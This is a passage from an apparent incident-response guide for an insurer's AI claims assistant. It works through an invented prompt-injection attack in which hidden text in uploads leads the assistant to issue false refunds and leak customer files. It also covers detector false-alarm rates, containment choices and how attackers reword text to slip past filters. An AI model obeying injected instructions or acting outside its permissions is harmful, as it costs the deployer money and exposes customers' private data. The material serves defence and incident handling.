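| Time limit | Critical: start containment within 15 minutes. Medium: review by the end of the shift |
| Evidence attached | Conversation, upload, tool calls, model and prompt versions |
| Runbook | How to confirm the request, turn off uploads and reach the incident commander |
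| Rule owner | Claims systems manager, who reviews it whenever the database or permissions change |

The alert remains useful after the insurer repairs the fault. Once the database enforces the limit, a refused request means somebody may be trying the attack, or the assistant has asked for the wrong file by mistake. If the database returns the file, the repair has failed.

OWASP scores an incident's severity from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions and uses the highest score. An incident that scores 2 for its effect on the system's function and 4 for its effect on data is therefore critical. This prevents four low scores from offsetting a high one, but it also tends to push ratings up. If each dimension independently had a 5% chance of scoring 4, 23% of incidents would be critical (1 − 0.95⁵).

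OWASP gives 15 minutes as an example of a time limit for starting to contain a critical incident. Suppose the alert appears at 2:10. If the analyst opens it at 2:15 and needs five minutes to read the upload and check the customer's rights, only five minutes remain. That isn't long enough to wake a manager and explain prompt injection, so the analyst needs to be authorized in advance to turn off uploads. The AI engineer can join at 2:30 and work out whether the assistant opened other files.

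OWASP also lists ready-made rules, one of which blocks the access key and notifies whoever is on call when more than 50 content checks from a single internet address fail within ten minutes. The insurer shouldn't copy this rule unchanged. Its customers have no keys of their own, so if all their conversations reach the provider through one key, blocking it would shut out everybody. The threshold is also too high for this fault. In the audit, 6 of 50 malicious uploads succeeded. At that rate, an attacker would need about eight attempts on average to succeed, and would have a 99.8% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, too few to trigger the rule.

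### Shared names for attacks

When an auditor, an AI engineer and a SOC analyst file tickets for the same event, the auditor may call it "malicious attachment", the engineer "jailbreak" and the analyst "data theft". Someone who searches the ticket system for one of these terms will miss the other two tickets.

ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives teams common names for attack techniques, such as "LLM Prompt Injection", "Poison Training Data" and "Denial of AI Service". It groups techniques by the attacker's goal and includes case studies, including one of the attack on MathGPT. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS and modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers and networks, which many SOC analysts already use.

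If the insurer attaches the technique's name to the audit finding, the alert rule, the incident ticket and the training exercise, anyone can find all four with one search. The insurer can also list the techniques that apply to the claims assistant and see which have no alert. The coalition recommends using ATLAS when planning defences and designing simulated attacks, and sending new techniques to MITRE after an incident. OWASP advises mapping every alert rule to ATLAS, ATT&CK or OWASP's own list of ten common vulnerabilities, where prompt injection has the code LLM01. The insurer should choose one as its main catalogue, or the auditor and the SOC will use different sets of names.

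ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks, so it has no entry for an assistant that misreads a receipt. An analyst who has to choose a technique as soon as an alert arrives may report an attack that never happened. It is safer to open the ticket as "unauthorised file request" and add "LLM Prompt Injection" after someone finds an injected instruction in the uploaded file.

### Why most alerts are false

As a live detector, the grading model from the previous section would catch 18 of the month's 20 violations, but it would also wrongly flag about 2,000 of the 200,000 conversations. The SOC would get about 2,020 alerts a month, and fewer than 1 in 100 would be real.

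In general, if a share *b* of conversations contain violations, the detector catches a share *s* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

share of alerts that are real = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is 0.0001, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.01, so 0.9% of alerts are real. A detector that caught every violation would raise this only to 1.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 clean conversation in 11,000. So when violations are this rare, a buyer should first ask for the false-alarm rate on traffic like the insurer's.

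At five minutes each, 2,018 alerts take 168 hours a month, roughly one person's full-time job. That person would close 111 false alarms for every real violation, and would probably get into the habit of closing alerts quickly. Automatic responses don't solve the problem. In one of the coalition's sample playbooks, software suspends the session of a user whose prompt looks malicious, then alerts the SOC. With this detector, it would cut off 2,000 innocent customers a month, some of them while they were reporting a burst pipe.

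OWASP suggests a fast check on everything, a slower analysis of whatever looks suspicious, and human review of the highest risks. Suppose the slower analysis keeps 90% of the real violations and 5% of the false alarms. Reviewers then receive 16 real alerts and 100 false ones, which take about 10 hours a month to review, but the insurer misses about four violations instead of two.

This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both models misread a customer who talks about her husband's claim, both will flag the conversation. If the second check kept half the false alarms, 1,000 would remain. The insurer should therefore test the second check on alerts the first has raised, not on ordinary conversations.

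The SOC can check each alert against the database log to see whether the assistant requested a file that didn't belong to the logged-in customer. Suppose it did in 15 of the 18 violations the detector catches. In the other three, it found another person's details through document search, which the database log doesn't cover. Suppose also that 0.2% of clean conversations involve someone else's file for a legitimate reason, such as a joint policy. Only 4 of the 2,000 false alarms would then remain.

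| Method | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Review time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 18 | 2,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| Detector and second filter | 16 | 100 | 14% | 10 hours |
| Detector and account data | 15 | 4 | 79% | 1.6 hours |

The figure of 4 is probably too low, because joint policyholders talk about each other's claims and a detector might flag those conversations. If a tenth of the false alarms came from them, 200 would remain. The rule in the alert table avoids most of these by checking who has a right to see the file rather than whose name is on it.

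The insurer can combine the two methods by paging someone at once for the 19 alerts that the account data supports and running the other 1,999 through the second filter. About 103 of those pass the filter and go to a queue for the next working day, including nearly all of the three remaining violations. The insurer then catches almost as many violations as it would with the detector alone, but reviews about 122 alerts instead of 2,018. Neither team could build this alone, because the AI team runs the detector and the SOC holds the account data.

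These rates are invented, and the insurer would have to measure its own. They would also change during an attack. If someone made 500 attempts in one night, a much larger share of that night's alerts would be real, and an analyst who had learned to expect false alarms might dismiss the first few. Grouping alerts by account or network makes such a burst easier to see.

### The boundary with the provider

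The coalition holds providers responsible for the robustness of the model, its built-in safeguards and the servers it runs on. Deployers, the organisations that use the model, are responsible for their prompts, their own filters, compliance monitoring and incident detection. Detecting incidents is therefore largely the insurer's job, though it can't see the provider's servers.

It can watch the model from outside. OWASP suggests sending the same "canary" inputs regularly and looking for changes in the answers. A change may mean that the provider has updated the model or that someone has tampered with it. To learn which, the insurer has to ask, and the provider has to answer only what the contract requires. OWASP advises companies to review their contracts for breach notification, service levels, liability and audit rights, but puts this review in the aftermath of an incident, when it is too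 late to negotiate. The insurer should settle these terms before it signs:

- **Notification.** The clause should state what triggers a notice, how soon it must arrive and who receives it. If only a confirmed breach of customer data counts, the provider needn't report a tampered model or a suspected intrusion. The insurer could ask for notice within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion that an event has affected its data or the model it uses.
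- **Log access.** The provider should find a request by its identifier, such as P-7f3a in the sample record, and hand over the details within a fixed time. It also has to keep them long enough. Suppose it deletes them after 30 days, and the insurer relies on the quarterly audit described earlier, which has a 60% chance of finding a given fault. The records from the start of a fault survive only if the fault began in the last 30 days before an audit (a one-in-three chance) and that audit finds it. That happens 20% of the time, so in the other 80% the records will be gone.
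- **Audit rights.** A large provider is unlikely to let thousands of customers inspect its servers. A recent report by an independent auditor is a more realistic request, along with the right to ask questions about it.
- **A named contact.** The insurer needs a person, a backup and a phone number that someone answers at night. An ordinary support form won't do when the insurer has 15 minutes.
- **Notice of changes.** The provider should announce new model versions and keep the old one available for a set period, or the AI team will have nothing to roll back to.
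- **A written explanation afterwards.** OWASP recommends asking for the root cause, the repairs and a statement that the incident is closed.

A small insurer may not get all of this from a large provider. If it has to choose, log access and the contact are probably the most important, since without them it may be unable to investigate at all. If it gets neither, it should keep fuller records of its own and give the assistant fewer permissions.

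The provider also needs a way to alert the insurer, because it may be the first to notice unusual use of the insurer's key. The coalition lists vendor alerts, staff reports and customer complaints as channels that a response team should monitor. If the contact address in the contract belongs to a purchasing manager who has left, the provider can meet its 24-hour deadline without anyone at the insurer reading the alert. Legal staff should also decide in advance which parts of a customer's conversation the insurer may send to the provider as evidence.

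### Three ways to staff the work

The first option is a **joint team** of security and AI staff who handle AI incidents. They share one leader, one set of records and one ticket system, so fewer hand-overs can go wrong. The team is expensive, though, and would often have little to do if it looked after only a single claims assistant. It can also create a new hand-over, because the SOC still has to decide which alerts to pass to it.

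Or the insurer could put an **AI specialist inside the SOC** to write better alert rules and teach the other analysts to read conversation logs. But one person working 40 hours covers only 24% of the week. Because the specialist sits with the SOC, they may also not hear that prompt version 42 went out that afternoon.

With an **on-call rota across teams**, the SOC handles the first review and calls an AI engineer when it needs one. With six engineers, each would be on call one week in six. They know the system but may know little about preserving evidence. An engineer woken at night might restart the assistant to clear the problem and lose any evidence held only in the running copy.

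False alarms largely determine whether a rota can work. If the insurer paged an engineer for every alert from the detector alone, it would send about 470 pages a week. With account data added, it would send between four and five.

OWASP recommends that organisations with fewer than 200 employees form a group of five to seven people who also have other jobs, and hire an outside firm for round-the-clock cover. Those with 200 to 2,000 employees should have a virtual team of eight to fifteen, in which a machine-learning engineer and a data scientist take weekly turns on call and senior SOC analysts learn about attacks on AI. Larger organisations, and any in a regulated sector, should set up a permanent capability with its own sub-teams. Insurance is regulated, so an insurer with 300 employees and one chatbot would be in the same group as a multinational bank. The number of AI systems and what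 they can do would be a better guide than the sector.

These structures are expert advice, and OWASP doesn't claim to have compared their results. Saul reports that the fastest teams among his customers at Amazon Web Services prepare better but don't have more tools or people. He gives no figures, and organisations that prepare well may be better run in other ways, which could also explain their speed. For this insurer, a rota plus one SOC analyst with AI training looks like the best value. The insurer can assemble a joint team when the commander declares an incident, which resembles OWASP's suggestion of a core team that always responds and specialists who join as needed.

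### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, the people responsible talk through a made-up incident. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. CISA reports that more than 50 specialists took part in the four-hour exercise. They included staff from OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, the FBI and the NSA. They worked through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system and discussed how their organisations would share information and coordinate. Participants said such an attack would need a different playbook from a typical hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

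A second exercise tested a draft of that playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA says about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises combined. The finished playbook, summarised in CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), covers voluntary information sharing between companies, CISA and other partners, so it is more useful for contacts between organisations than for dividing work inside one.

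CISA's accounts of the exercises list objectives, such as finding weaknesses in response plans, and quote participants who found the day valuable. Several of those participants sell AI security products. The accounts don't report a measured gain. They don't give response times, compare participants with organisations that didn't take part, or test whether anyone handled a later incident better.

In-Q-Tel's exercise is shorter and concerns a malfunction. In a 60-minute role-play, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool while officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The players have to decide what to do about the tool. This is good practice for cases where no SOC alert would fire, but Brennen reports neither the number of participants nor any results. One of the topics she lists for a response policy would also suit an exercise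 at the insurer, namely whether to stop an attacker at once or watch for a while to learn more. The SOC may want to watch, while the legal team may worry that another customer's file might leak.

The coalition recommends quarterly tabletops with varied scenarios and hands-on drills that measure response times. Saul wants machine-learning engineers and business owners to take part. The insurer could use its own hidden-instruction alert as the scenario and record how many minutes it takes for someone to read the upload, for the group to agree on who may turn off uploads, and for someone to reach the provider. Somebody should actually call the provider's emergency number during this first exercise. Three months later, the insurer would time the same steps with a different scenario, because repeating the first would mostly test memory. Two exercises can expose particular failures, but they can't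 prove that practice helps.

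## Containing, investigating and repairing an AI incident

The insurer repaired the October fault with a database rule, so a hidden instruction in an upload can no longer open someone else's file. After the retest, it turned uploads back on. But the model still follows some hidden instructions, and the refund tool checks only that a refund is within the $50 limit, not that the insurer owes it. In this invented incident, somebody exploits this on a Saturday night in November.

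The insurer has to write its own steps for such a night. SP 800-61r3 doesn't spell them out because, according to NIST's *Incident Response*, the details change too often and vary too much between organisations for one static publication. The steps below use the division of work from the previous section and draw on the Coalition for Secure AI's advice on containment and recovery.

### The first night

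The first false refund goes out at 20:04. Refunds rise by about half that evening, not enough to set off an alert that fires when they double. At 21:40 one bank account receives its tenth refund of the day, which triggers a fraud rule.

| Time | Who acts | Decision | Evidence saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:44 | SOC analyst on duty | Finds no duplicate charge behind the refunds and rates the alert critical | The alert, refund numbers and matching conversations |
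| 21:47 | SOC analyst | Suspends log deletion and copies the evidence before changing anything | Uploaded files, open conversations, tool calls, current configuration |
| 21:52 | SOC analyst | Turns off uploads; pages the AI engineer and the incident commander | Time of the change |
| 21:58 | AI engineer | Sees one more refund and traces it to a conversation that began before 21:52 | Everything the model received in that conversation |
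| 22:03 | Incident commander | Declares an incident and has the engineer disable the refund tool | The decision, the reason and the time |
| 22:15 | Fraud team | Asks the payment company to hold unsettled refunds; locks five policyholder accounts | Login records and bank account numbers |
| 22:40 | Vendor manager | Asks the provider to keep its records of the affected requests | The identifiers sent and the provider's reply |
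| 23:30 | Incident commander | Lets the assistant keep answering questions, without uploads or refunds | A list of customers waiting for refunds |
| Sunday, 09:00 | AI engineer and SOC analyst | Start replaying conversations and searching for earlier cases | Every replay, including those where nothing goes wrong |
| Sunday, 11:00 | Head of legal | Decides whom the insurer must notify, and by when (the next section covers this) | The facts known at that hour |

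The attacker receives 31 refunds, worth about $1,500.

The analyst spends five minutes copying evidence while refunds are still going out. According to TechTarget, CISA warns that responders who act on affected systems before saving data can lose evidence held only in memory. At 16 false refunds an hour, the delay costs the insurer about $65, a small price for the full text of the open conversations. If the assistant were sending medical reports to strangers, the analyst should turn off uploads first, even if some evidence is lost.

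Turning off uploads doesn't stop the refunds entirely, because the text of an earlier upload remains in any conversation still open. The engineer notices within minutes because she keeps watching the payment ledger instead of assuming the change worked.

The fraud team locks the attacker's accounts only after the refund tool is off. According to Security Magazine, a joint government advisory lists acting too early as a common mistake, because an intruder who notices can change methods. If the insurer had locked the five accounts at 21:44, the attacker could have moved to a sixth while refunds still worked.

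### Comparing the containment choices

Saul has seen customers at Amazon Web Services improvise containment and do more damage than the attacker. He writes that stopping an agent partway through a task can corrupt records in other systems, and that rolling back a model can break services that depend on it. He recommends working out the containment options for each component in advance, with the business cost of each option and the name of someone who can accept it. For the claims assistant, the result might look like this.

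| Choice | Speed | Harm stopped | Service lost | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the refund tool | A minute or two | All refunds by the assistant, however the attacker reaches it | Refunds wait for a person | Very little |
| Revoke the assistant's credentials | Minutes, but some tokens work until they expire | Anything done with those credentials | File look-ups as well as refunds | The list of active sessions, unless someone exports it first |
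| Restrict users | Minutes | Fraud from accounts already identified | Little, unless innocent customers share a blocked network | The attacker's next moves |
| Roll back the prompt or model | Minutes for a prompt, perhaps hours for a model | Some, if a recent change made the fault worse | Little, unless other software needs the new version | The running configuration, unless someone saves it |
| Switch to people | An hour or more at night | The assistant's errors, though staff can be deceived too | Customers wait much longer | Very little |
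| Shut the assistant down | Minutes | Everything the assistant does, but not payments already queued | Every conversation | Open conversations and anything held in memory |

Saul also asks teams to state the cost of doing nothing. In the 35 hours from 22:00 on Saturday to 09:00 on Monday, the insurer would pay out 560 more refunds at the attacker's pace, or about $28,000. Shutting the assistant down for those hours would turn away about 9,700 conversations. Disabling the refund tool would stop the loss just as completely and affect about 2,900, if 30% of conversations concern refunds. Leaving only uploads off would affect about 490, but the refund at 21:58 shows that this isn't enough by itself. The commander's choice is fairly easy here. It would be harder if the assistant were giving wrong medical advice, since there would be no single tool to disable.

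NIST's catalogue of security controls also allows for partial shutdowns, as *IR-4 Incident Handling* lists orderly degradation and a return to manual operation as possible responses alongside shutdown. The people who take over need to know what the assistant left unfinished. If the engineer disables the tool after the payment company has accepted a refund but before the assistant has noted it in the claims file, a clerk may pay it again on Monday. Somebody should compare the ledger with the claims files before staff start on the queue.

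The coalition matches containment to the system's design. It suggests disabling tools for an agent, quarantining the data source for a system that retrieves documents, and resetting memory for one that remembers past conversations. A reset also erases evidence, so responders have to copy it first. For a basic language model, the coalition suggests reducing the randomness setting, which seems unlikely to help here. Lower randomness makes the most likely reply more common, and for some uploads that reply may be the false refund.

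None of these choices helps much if the attacker has compromised the model provider. OWASP (2025) gives separate advice for that case and for attacks through other suppliers. The insurer would have to stop using the provider's service until it had reason to trust the provider again, so it needs a plan for answering customers without the model.

### Why isolating one machine may not stop an agent

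In a conventional intrusion, responders often disconnect an infected computer from the network, but the claims assistant runs across several systems. The model runs at the provider, the insurer's software runs on several servers, and the payment company processes the refunds. If the engineer disconnects one server, the others take over its conversations. Even if she disconnects them all, refunds already in the payment company's queue will go out.

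An agent's access depends on its credentials. The payment company accepts a request because it carries a valid token, no matter which machine sent it. If an attacker has copied the token, the copy will still work after the insurer switches off its servers. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop therefore wanted more work on "authorization-scoped containment", which means limiting what an agent's identity may do instead of isolating a machine.

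Even revoking a credential can take time to work. Some services check only whether a token has expired, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If tokens last an hour and the insurer revokes the underlying credential at a random moment, the current token has half an hour left on average. At 16 refunds an hour, that allows 8 more refunds. The insurer should ask the payment company whether it can cancel active tokens immediately, and shorten their lifetime if it can't.

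Responders also have to look for anything the agent created while someone else was influencing it. The TechRadar columnist lists new app authorisations, published software packages, changes to code repositories, automatic notifications to outside addresses and notes left for other agents. Any of these could restart the incident after the original credential is removed. This search takes an hour for the claims assistant, which can do little besides read a file and issue a refund, but it could take weeks for an agent with a company-wide email account.

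Some attacks will be over before a person has read the alert. Workshop participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may move faster than human responders, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A simple automatic limit would have helped on Saturday. The attacker used three bank accounts, so a refund tool that stopped after three refunds to one account in a day would have paid out at most 9 times instead of 31. (Tests of more ambitious automated responses come up later, with the other studies.)

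### Investigating a fault that comes and goes

On Sunday morning the AI engineer gives one of the attacker's files to a copy of the assistant. The copy replies that it can't find a duplicate charge, and it doesn't issue a refund. When a model's answers vary, one replay without the fault is weak evidence, so she has to measure how often the fault occurs.

She first rebuilds Saturday's system from the saved records, with the same model version, system prompt and retrieved documents. A dummy payment tool returns the results the real one gave. If the provider has withdrawn that model version, the replay tests a different system, and her report should include that fact.

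She then replays one of the conversations 200 times. The assistant issues the false refund in 38 runs, or 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 24%. She deletes the hidden text from the file, changes nothing else, and replays the conversation another 200 times. The assistant issues no false refunds, so the rate without the hidden text is probably below 1.5%. This comparison is much better evidence that the hidden text caused the refunds than a single replay that produced a false refund would be, because an assistant that sometimes issues false refunds without the hidden text could produce one by chance.

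The investigators can use the same method to test other explanations. The insurer replaced prompt version 41 with version 42 on 2 November. With version 41, the assistant issues the false refund in 4 runs out of 200, or 2%. A difference this large between the two versions would very rarely occur by chance. The new prompt made an existing fault far more common, so rolling back to version 41 would reduce the losses but not end them. The investigators also have to search for cases from before 2 November.

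The engineer can check the replay's 19% success rate against the logs, which show 158 uploads with the hidden text on Saturday and 31 refunds, a rate of 20%. If she had found only 60 such uploads, she would have expected about 11 refunds, and the 31 would lead her to look for another route into the system. The 19% applies only to this text, and another attacker's wording might succeed much more or much less often.

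Searching the logs for the hidden text finds copies of the same attack but misses reworded ones. A search by account, network and bank details finds the same attacker with a new text. The broadest search starts from the harm. The SOC analyst goes through a year's refunds, about 240,000 of them, and lists those with no duplicate charge behind them. There are 42:

- 31 from Saturday night.
- 3 from late October, with the same hidden text. The logs show about 140 attempts that week, which fits the 2% rate for version 41. The attacker was probably practising.
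- 8 spread over the year, with no upload and nothing to connect the customers.

This search works whatever the attacker wrote, but it finds only harm that leaves a trace in the ledger, so it misses customers who were owed a refund and didn't get one.

The team also has to ask what else the attacker could have reached. AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* has seven elements, each covering a way that components can interact or be modified. The first is the access the organisation intended. The coalition also asks whether any safeguard failed, whether anyone altered the prompts and whether sensitive information left the system. The database log contains no successful request for a stranger's file, so October's repair was still working.

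A model can help analysts read 158 conversations, but the coalition warns that attackers can target AI tools used in forensic work. An analyst who asks a model to summarise a malicious upload also gives it the instruction hidden inside. The model should run in an isolated environment with no tools, and a person should check any important finding against the original record.

### Repair and its limits

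The insurer could add a filter that looks for hidden instructions in uploads. If it caught 90% of them, the attack's success rate would fall from 19% to 1.9%, but an attacker who tried 158 times would still expect 3 refunds and have a 95% chance of getting at least one. These figures assume that the attacker keeps using the same text, but a real attacker would reword it until it got through. Dehghantanha concludes that cleaning the input and separating it from instructions help but aren't yet reliable.

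Changing **permissions** does more. The insurer can have the refund tool look up the charge in the ledger and refuse if the customer hasn't paid twice. With that check, the tool would have rejected all 31 refunds, whatever led the model to request them. October's repair worked the same way but protected only customer files, so the insurer should now go through every action the assistant can take and ask what would happen if an attacker chose it.

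Some legitimate refunds don't involve a duplicate charge, such as a fee the insurer promised to waive. A person could approve those. In its framework for AI agents, the Singapore regulator IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of that approval because people tend to trust automated suggestions too readily. Approving all of the roughly 670 refunds a day, at two minutes each, would take 22 hours of work. If the ledger can confirm 95% of them, staff need to review only about 33, which takes about an hour. They are also more likely to read 33 carefully, and the insurer can test whether they do by adding a few false requests to the queue.

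The team also has to remove any **poisoned data**. Dehghantanha's survey lists places where an attacker's influence can persist, including the session, the search index, the agent's memory and its access tokens. The engineer ends every conversation that contains the hidden text. She then checks whether any software copied the uploads into the document index or the notes on a claim, where the assistant could read them again later. If it did, she rebuilds the index from a copy made before the first known attempt in October, because a copy from the Friday before the incident would be too recent. The coalition also advises tracking which user inputs go into training data. If the insurer trains its grading model on past conversations, it should exclude the ones that contain the hidden text or label them as attacks.

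**Retraining** the model is rarely a deployer's decision. The insurer can send the examples to the provider, which may use them in a later version. That could make the fault less common, but it may take months and may change how the assistant behaves elsewhere. The insurer shouldn't keep refunds turned off while it waits, since the ledger check already limits the damage the fault can cause.

### Retesting and returning to service

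An auditor who didn't build the repair tests it in the safe copy. She sends the 31 recorded refund requests directly to the new tool, which should refuse every one, and then sends valid requests, which it should accept. She replays the attacker's uploads through the whole assistant. Finally, she runs the night's events past the alert rules to find out when the SOC would now learn of the attack. If that time is still 21:40, the insurer has not yet repaired its detection.

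The coalition recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and leadership approval at key stages. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, reports that the May guidance from six national agencies similarly favours introducing AI agents incrementally. The insurer might restore automatic refunds for 5% of customers, then 25%, then everyone.

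The length of each stage depends on how rare a fault the insurer hopes to catch. Suppose the new check wrongly blocks a legitimate refund in 1 conversation out of 500. By the rule of three, the insurer needs about 1,500 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. With 5% of customers, or about 330 conversations a day, that takes four and a half days. With 25%, it takes less than a day. A tiny first stage limits the damage but may reveal little over a weekend. A week without incidents also isn't evidence that the repair stops attackers, because they may not be among the chosen customers or may have left.

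Someone has to decide before the trial starts what would end it. The commander could require the engineer to disable refunds again if one refund has no matching charge or if complaints double. The record of the decision to return to full service should include who made it and the remaining risk, which here is that the model still follows some hidden instructions.

The insurer then adds the attacker's file, several reworded versions of it, and the direct test of the refund tool to its fixed test set. It also runs the search for refunds without a duplicate charge every day, so that refunds like October's three practice ones would show up the next morning. The coalition suggests holding a review within one to two weeks that examines the system rather than blaming individuals. At this review, the insurer should ask why October's retest covered only customer files.

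### When there is no attacker

The eight scattered refunds turn out to be the result of a malfunction. In each case, the customer had paid two different charges of the same amount, such as a $45 inspection fee and a $45 towing fee, and the assistant treated one as a duplicate. Malfunctions also need a response, but different people do most of the work.

The AI engineer leads the response. A SOC analyst spends an hour looking for links between the eight customers, finds none, and steps back but stays available in case one turns up. There are no accounts to lock, and the team can investigate openly because there is nobody to tip off. Rolling back a prompt is a better option than it was on Saturday, because no one is searching for a way around it. The claims manager decides how much error is tolerable and how to treat the customers, who did nothing wrong and should not receive a fraud letter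 about $45.

The insurer can also predict next year's harm from this year's failure rate, because customers don't try harder when a fault exists. Eight errors in 240,000 refunds is 1 in 30,000, and about eight more are likely next year if nothing changes. In Saturday's attack, by contrast, the number of failures depended on how often the attacker tried.

The engineer should not confuse that overall rate with the rate in a replay. When she replays one of the eight conversations 500 times, the error recurs 15 times, or 3%. That is about 900 times the overall rate, because she chose a conversation that had already gone wrong. She uses the replay to find the cause and test a repair, and the ledger search to count the affected customers.

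The new ledger check would also stop these refunds, as long as it compares the type of charge as well as the amount. But the same confusion could lead the assistant to mistake a true duplicate for two different charges and refuse a refund the customer is owed. A ledger search would not reveal that error, so the engineer also has to read a sample of refusals.

### The October 2026 key practices

The most detailed official steps for handling an agent that acts outside its limits are ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. They are mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. Neither of the insurer's incidents is a control incident under the agencies' definition, because an injected action counts as instructed and the assistant didn't override any control in the eight mistaken refunds, but most of the steps are still useful. The table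 applies the response and recovery practices, as National Law Review summarises them, to the claims assistant.

| What the agencies advise | What carries over to the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Keep model weights, checkpoints, environments, logs and rejected tool calls, as far as the investigation needs them | The insurer has no weights. It saves versions, prompts and documents, and asks the provider to preserve the rest. |
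| Have people verify key facts, and cross-check with models from a different family | All of it |
| Examine similar agents for the same failure | The insurer checks the staff version of the assistant, which has wider permissions. |
| Shut down affected runs automatically and pause similar agents | Automatic limits suit the refund tool. Pausing the whole assistant leaves customers waiting. |
| Revoke the credentials the agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments and close any routes back in | All of it, with help from the payment company |
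| Before restarting, rebuild from verified copies and confirm that monitors, network limits, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work | All of it |
| Check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it | All of it |
| Record the decision to restart and the remaining risk, and write a report | All of it |
| After an incident in training, avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect | Relevant only if the insurer trains models on its conversations |

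The main difference is that pausing an insurer's assistant after a storm leaves people with damaged roofs waiting for an answer, while a laboratory that pauses a training run loses time and computing power. The insurer therefore needs finer controls than a single off switch. The agencies also want shutdown policies for cases where monitoring fails or someone tampers with it, The Vanguard USA reports. The insurer could easily adopt such a policy by having the refund tool stop whenever the log feed does.

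The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review's summary, written by lawyers, expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. It advises companies to reconcile the evidence requirements with their privacy and deletion rules before an incident, and to involve counsel in after-action reports, since the agencies don't address legal privilege.

The TechRadar columnist complains that the agencies neglect the outsiders whom agents harm. He writes that none of the organisations affected in this year's disclosed incidents was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He adds that the agencies' list of layers to monitor (model, surrounding software, host and network) omits identity, meaning the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The agencies also tell the laboratory to revoke only credentials "under the organization's control", which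 leaves everyone else to revoke their own.

The agencies ask the responsible organisation to notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including third parties that weren't its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. But the columnist is right that these instructions don't help an outsider who hasn't yet heard from the laboratory, because they only tell the laboratory what to do. NIST may address agentic AI further in later phases, according to ExecutiveGov.

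The insurer could easily be the outsider. Suppose a roof-repair firm uses an agent to send invoices through the insurer's supplier portal, and one night the agent starts changing other firms' bank details. The insurer can't shut down the agent or read its prompts, but it can revoke the agent's access to the portal, save the portal's logs, reverse the changes and look for any new accounts the agent created. It also has to phone the repair firm, which may not know anything is wrong. Before restoring access, the insurer should replay the recorded requests against its own controls, even if the firm or its vendor says the agent has been fixed.

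## Reporting an incident outside the organisation

At 11:00 on Sunday, the insurer's head of legal has to decide whom to notify about the false refunds. In the example so far, the attacker got only money. Suppose instead that at 10:30 that morning the SOC analyst finds that the assistant also gave the attacker parts of 40 other customers' files, including medical letters. The assistant retrieved them through document search, which October's database rule doesn't cover.

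### Who needs to know

People outside the insurer need the news for different reasons:

- **Regulators** can check how the insurer is handling the incident and whether other companies have the same problem.
- **Customers** whose files leaked can watch for fraud, and may want to know that a stranger has read about their health.
- **Affected outsiders**, such as the payment company, can block transfers and cancel tokens.
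- **The model provider** can preserve its records and look for the same hidden text in other companies' traffic.
- **Other developers and deployers** can test their own systems against the attack.
- **The public** can judge whether to trust the insurer with their own files.

One incident can start several reporting deadlines because laws differ in what triggers a report, which company is responsible and when the deadline starts to run. *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents*, a law firm's client alert published by The Legal 500 (2026), advises companies whose AI has acted outside its limits to check product-safety, consumer-protection, contract, privacy and cybersecurity rules. It adds that the organisation that developed or deployed the AI may be liable, as well as the one whose data leaked.

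### The deadlines

The first four rows cover laws written for AI. The others apply whether or not an AI system was involved.

| Law and trigger | Who reports | Deadline | Clock starts | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: serious incident with a high-risk system | Provider of the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | When the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
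| EU AI Act, Article 55: serious incident with a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" | Provider of the model | Without undue delay | No fixed moment | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53: critical safety incident | Frontier developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act: critical safety incident | Large AI developer | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |
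| EU data-protection law (GDPR): breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Organisation that controls the data | 72 hours to the regulator; without undue delay to people at high risk | Awareness | 2018 |
| EU NIS2 Directive: significant incident in an essential or important service | Operator of the service | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller report | Awareness | October 2024, through national laws |
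| EU financial-sector law (DORA): major technology incident | Financial firm, including most insurers | 4 hours after classification, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | Classification and awareness | January 2025 |
| New York financial cybersecurity rules: qualifying cybersecurity incident | Firm licensed by the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | When the firm determines that an incident occurred | In force |
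| California breach law: theft of certain personal data | Business that holds the data | 30 days to affected residents | Discovery | 1 January 2026 |

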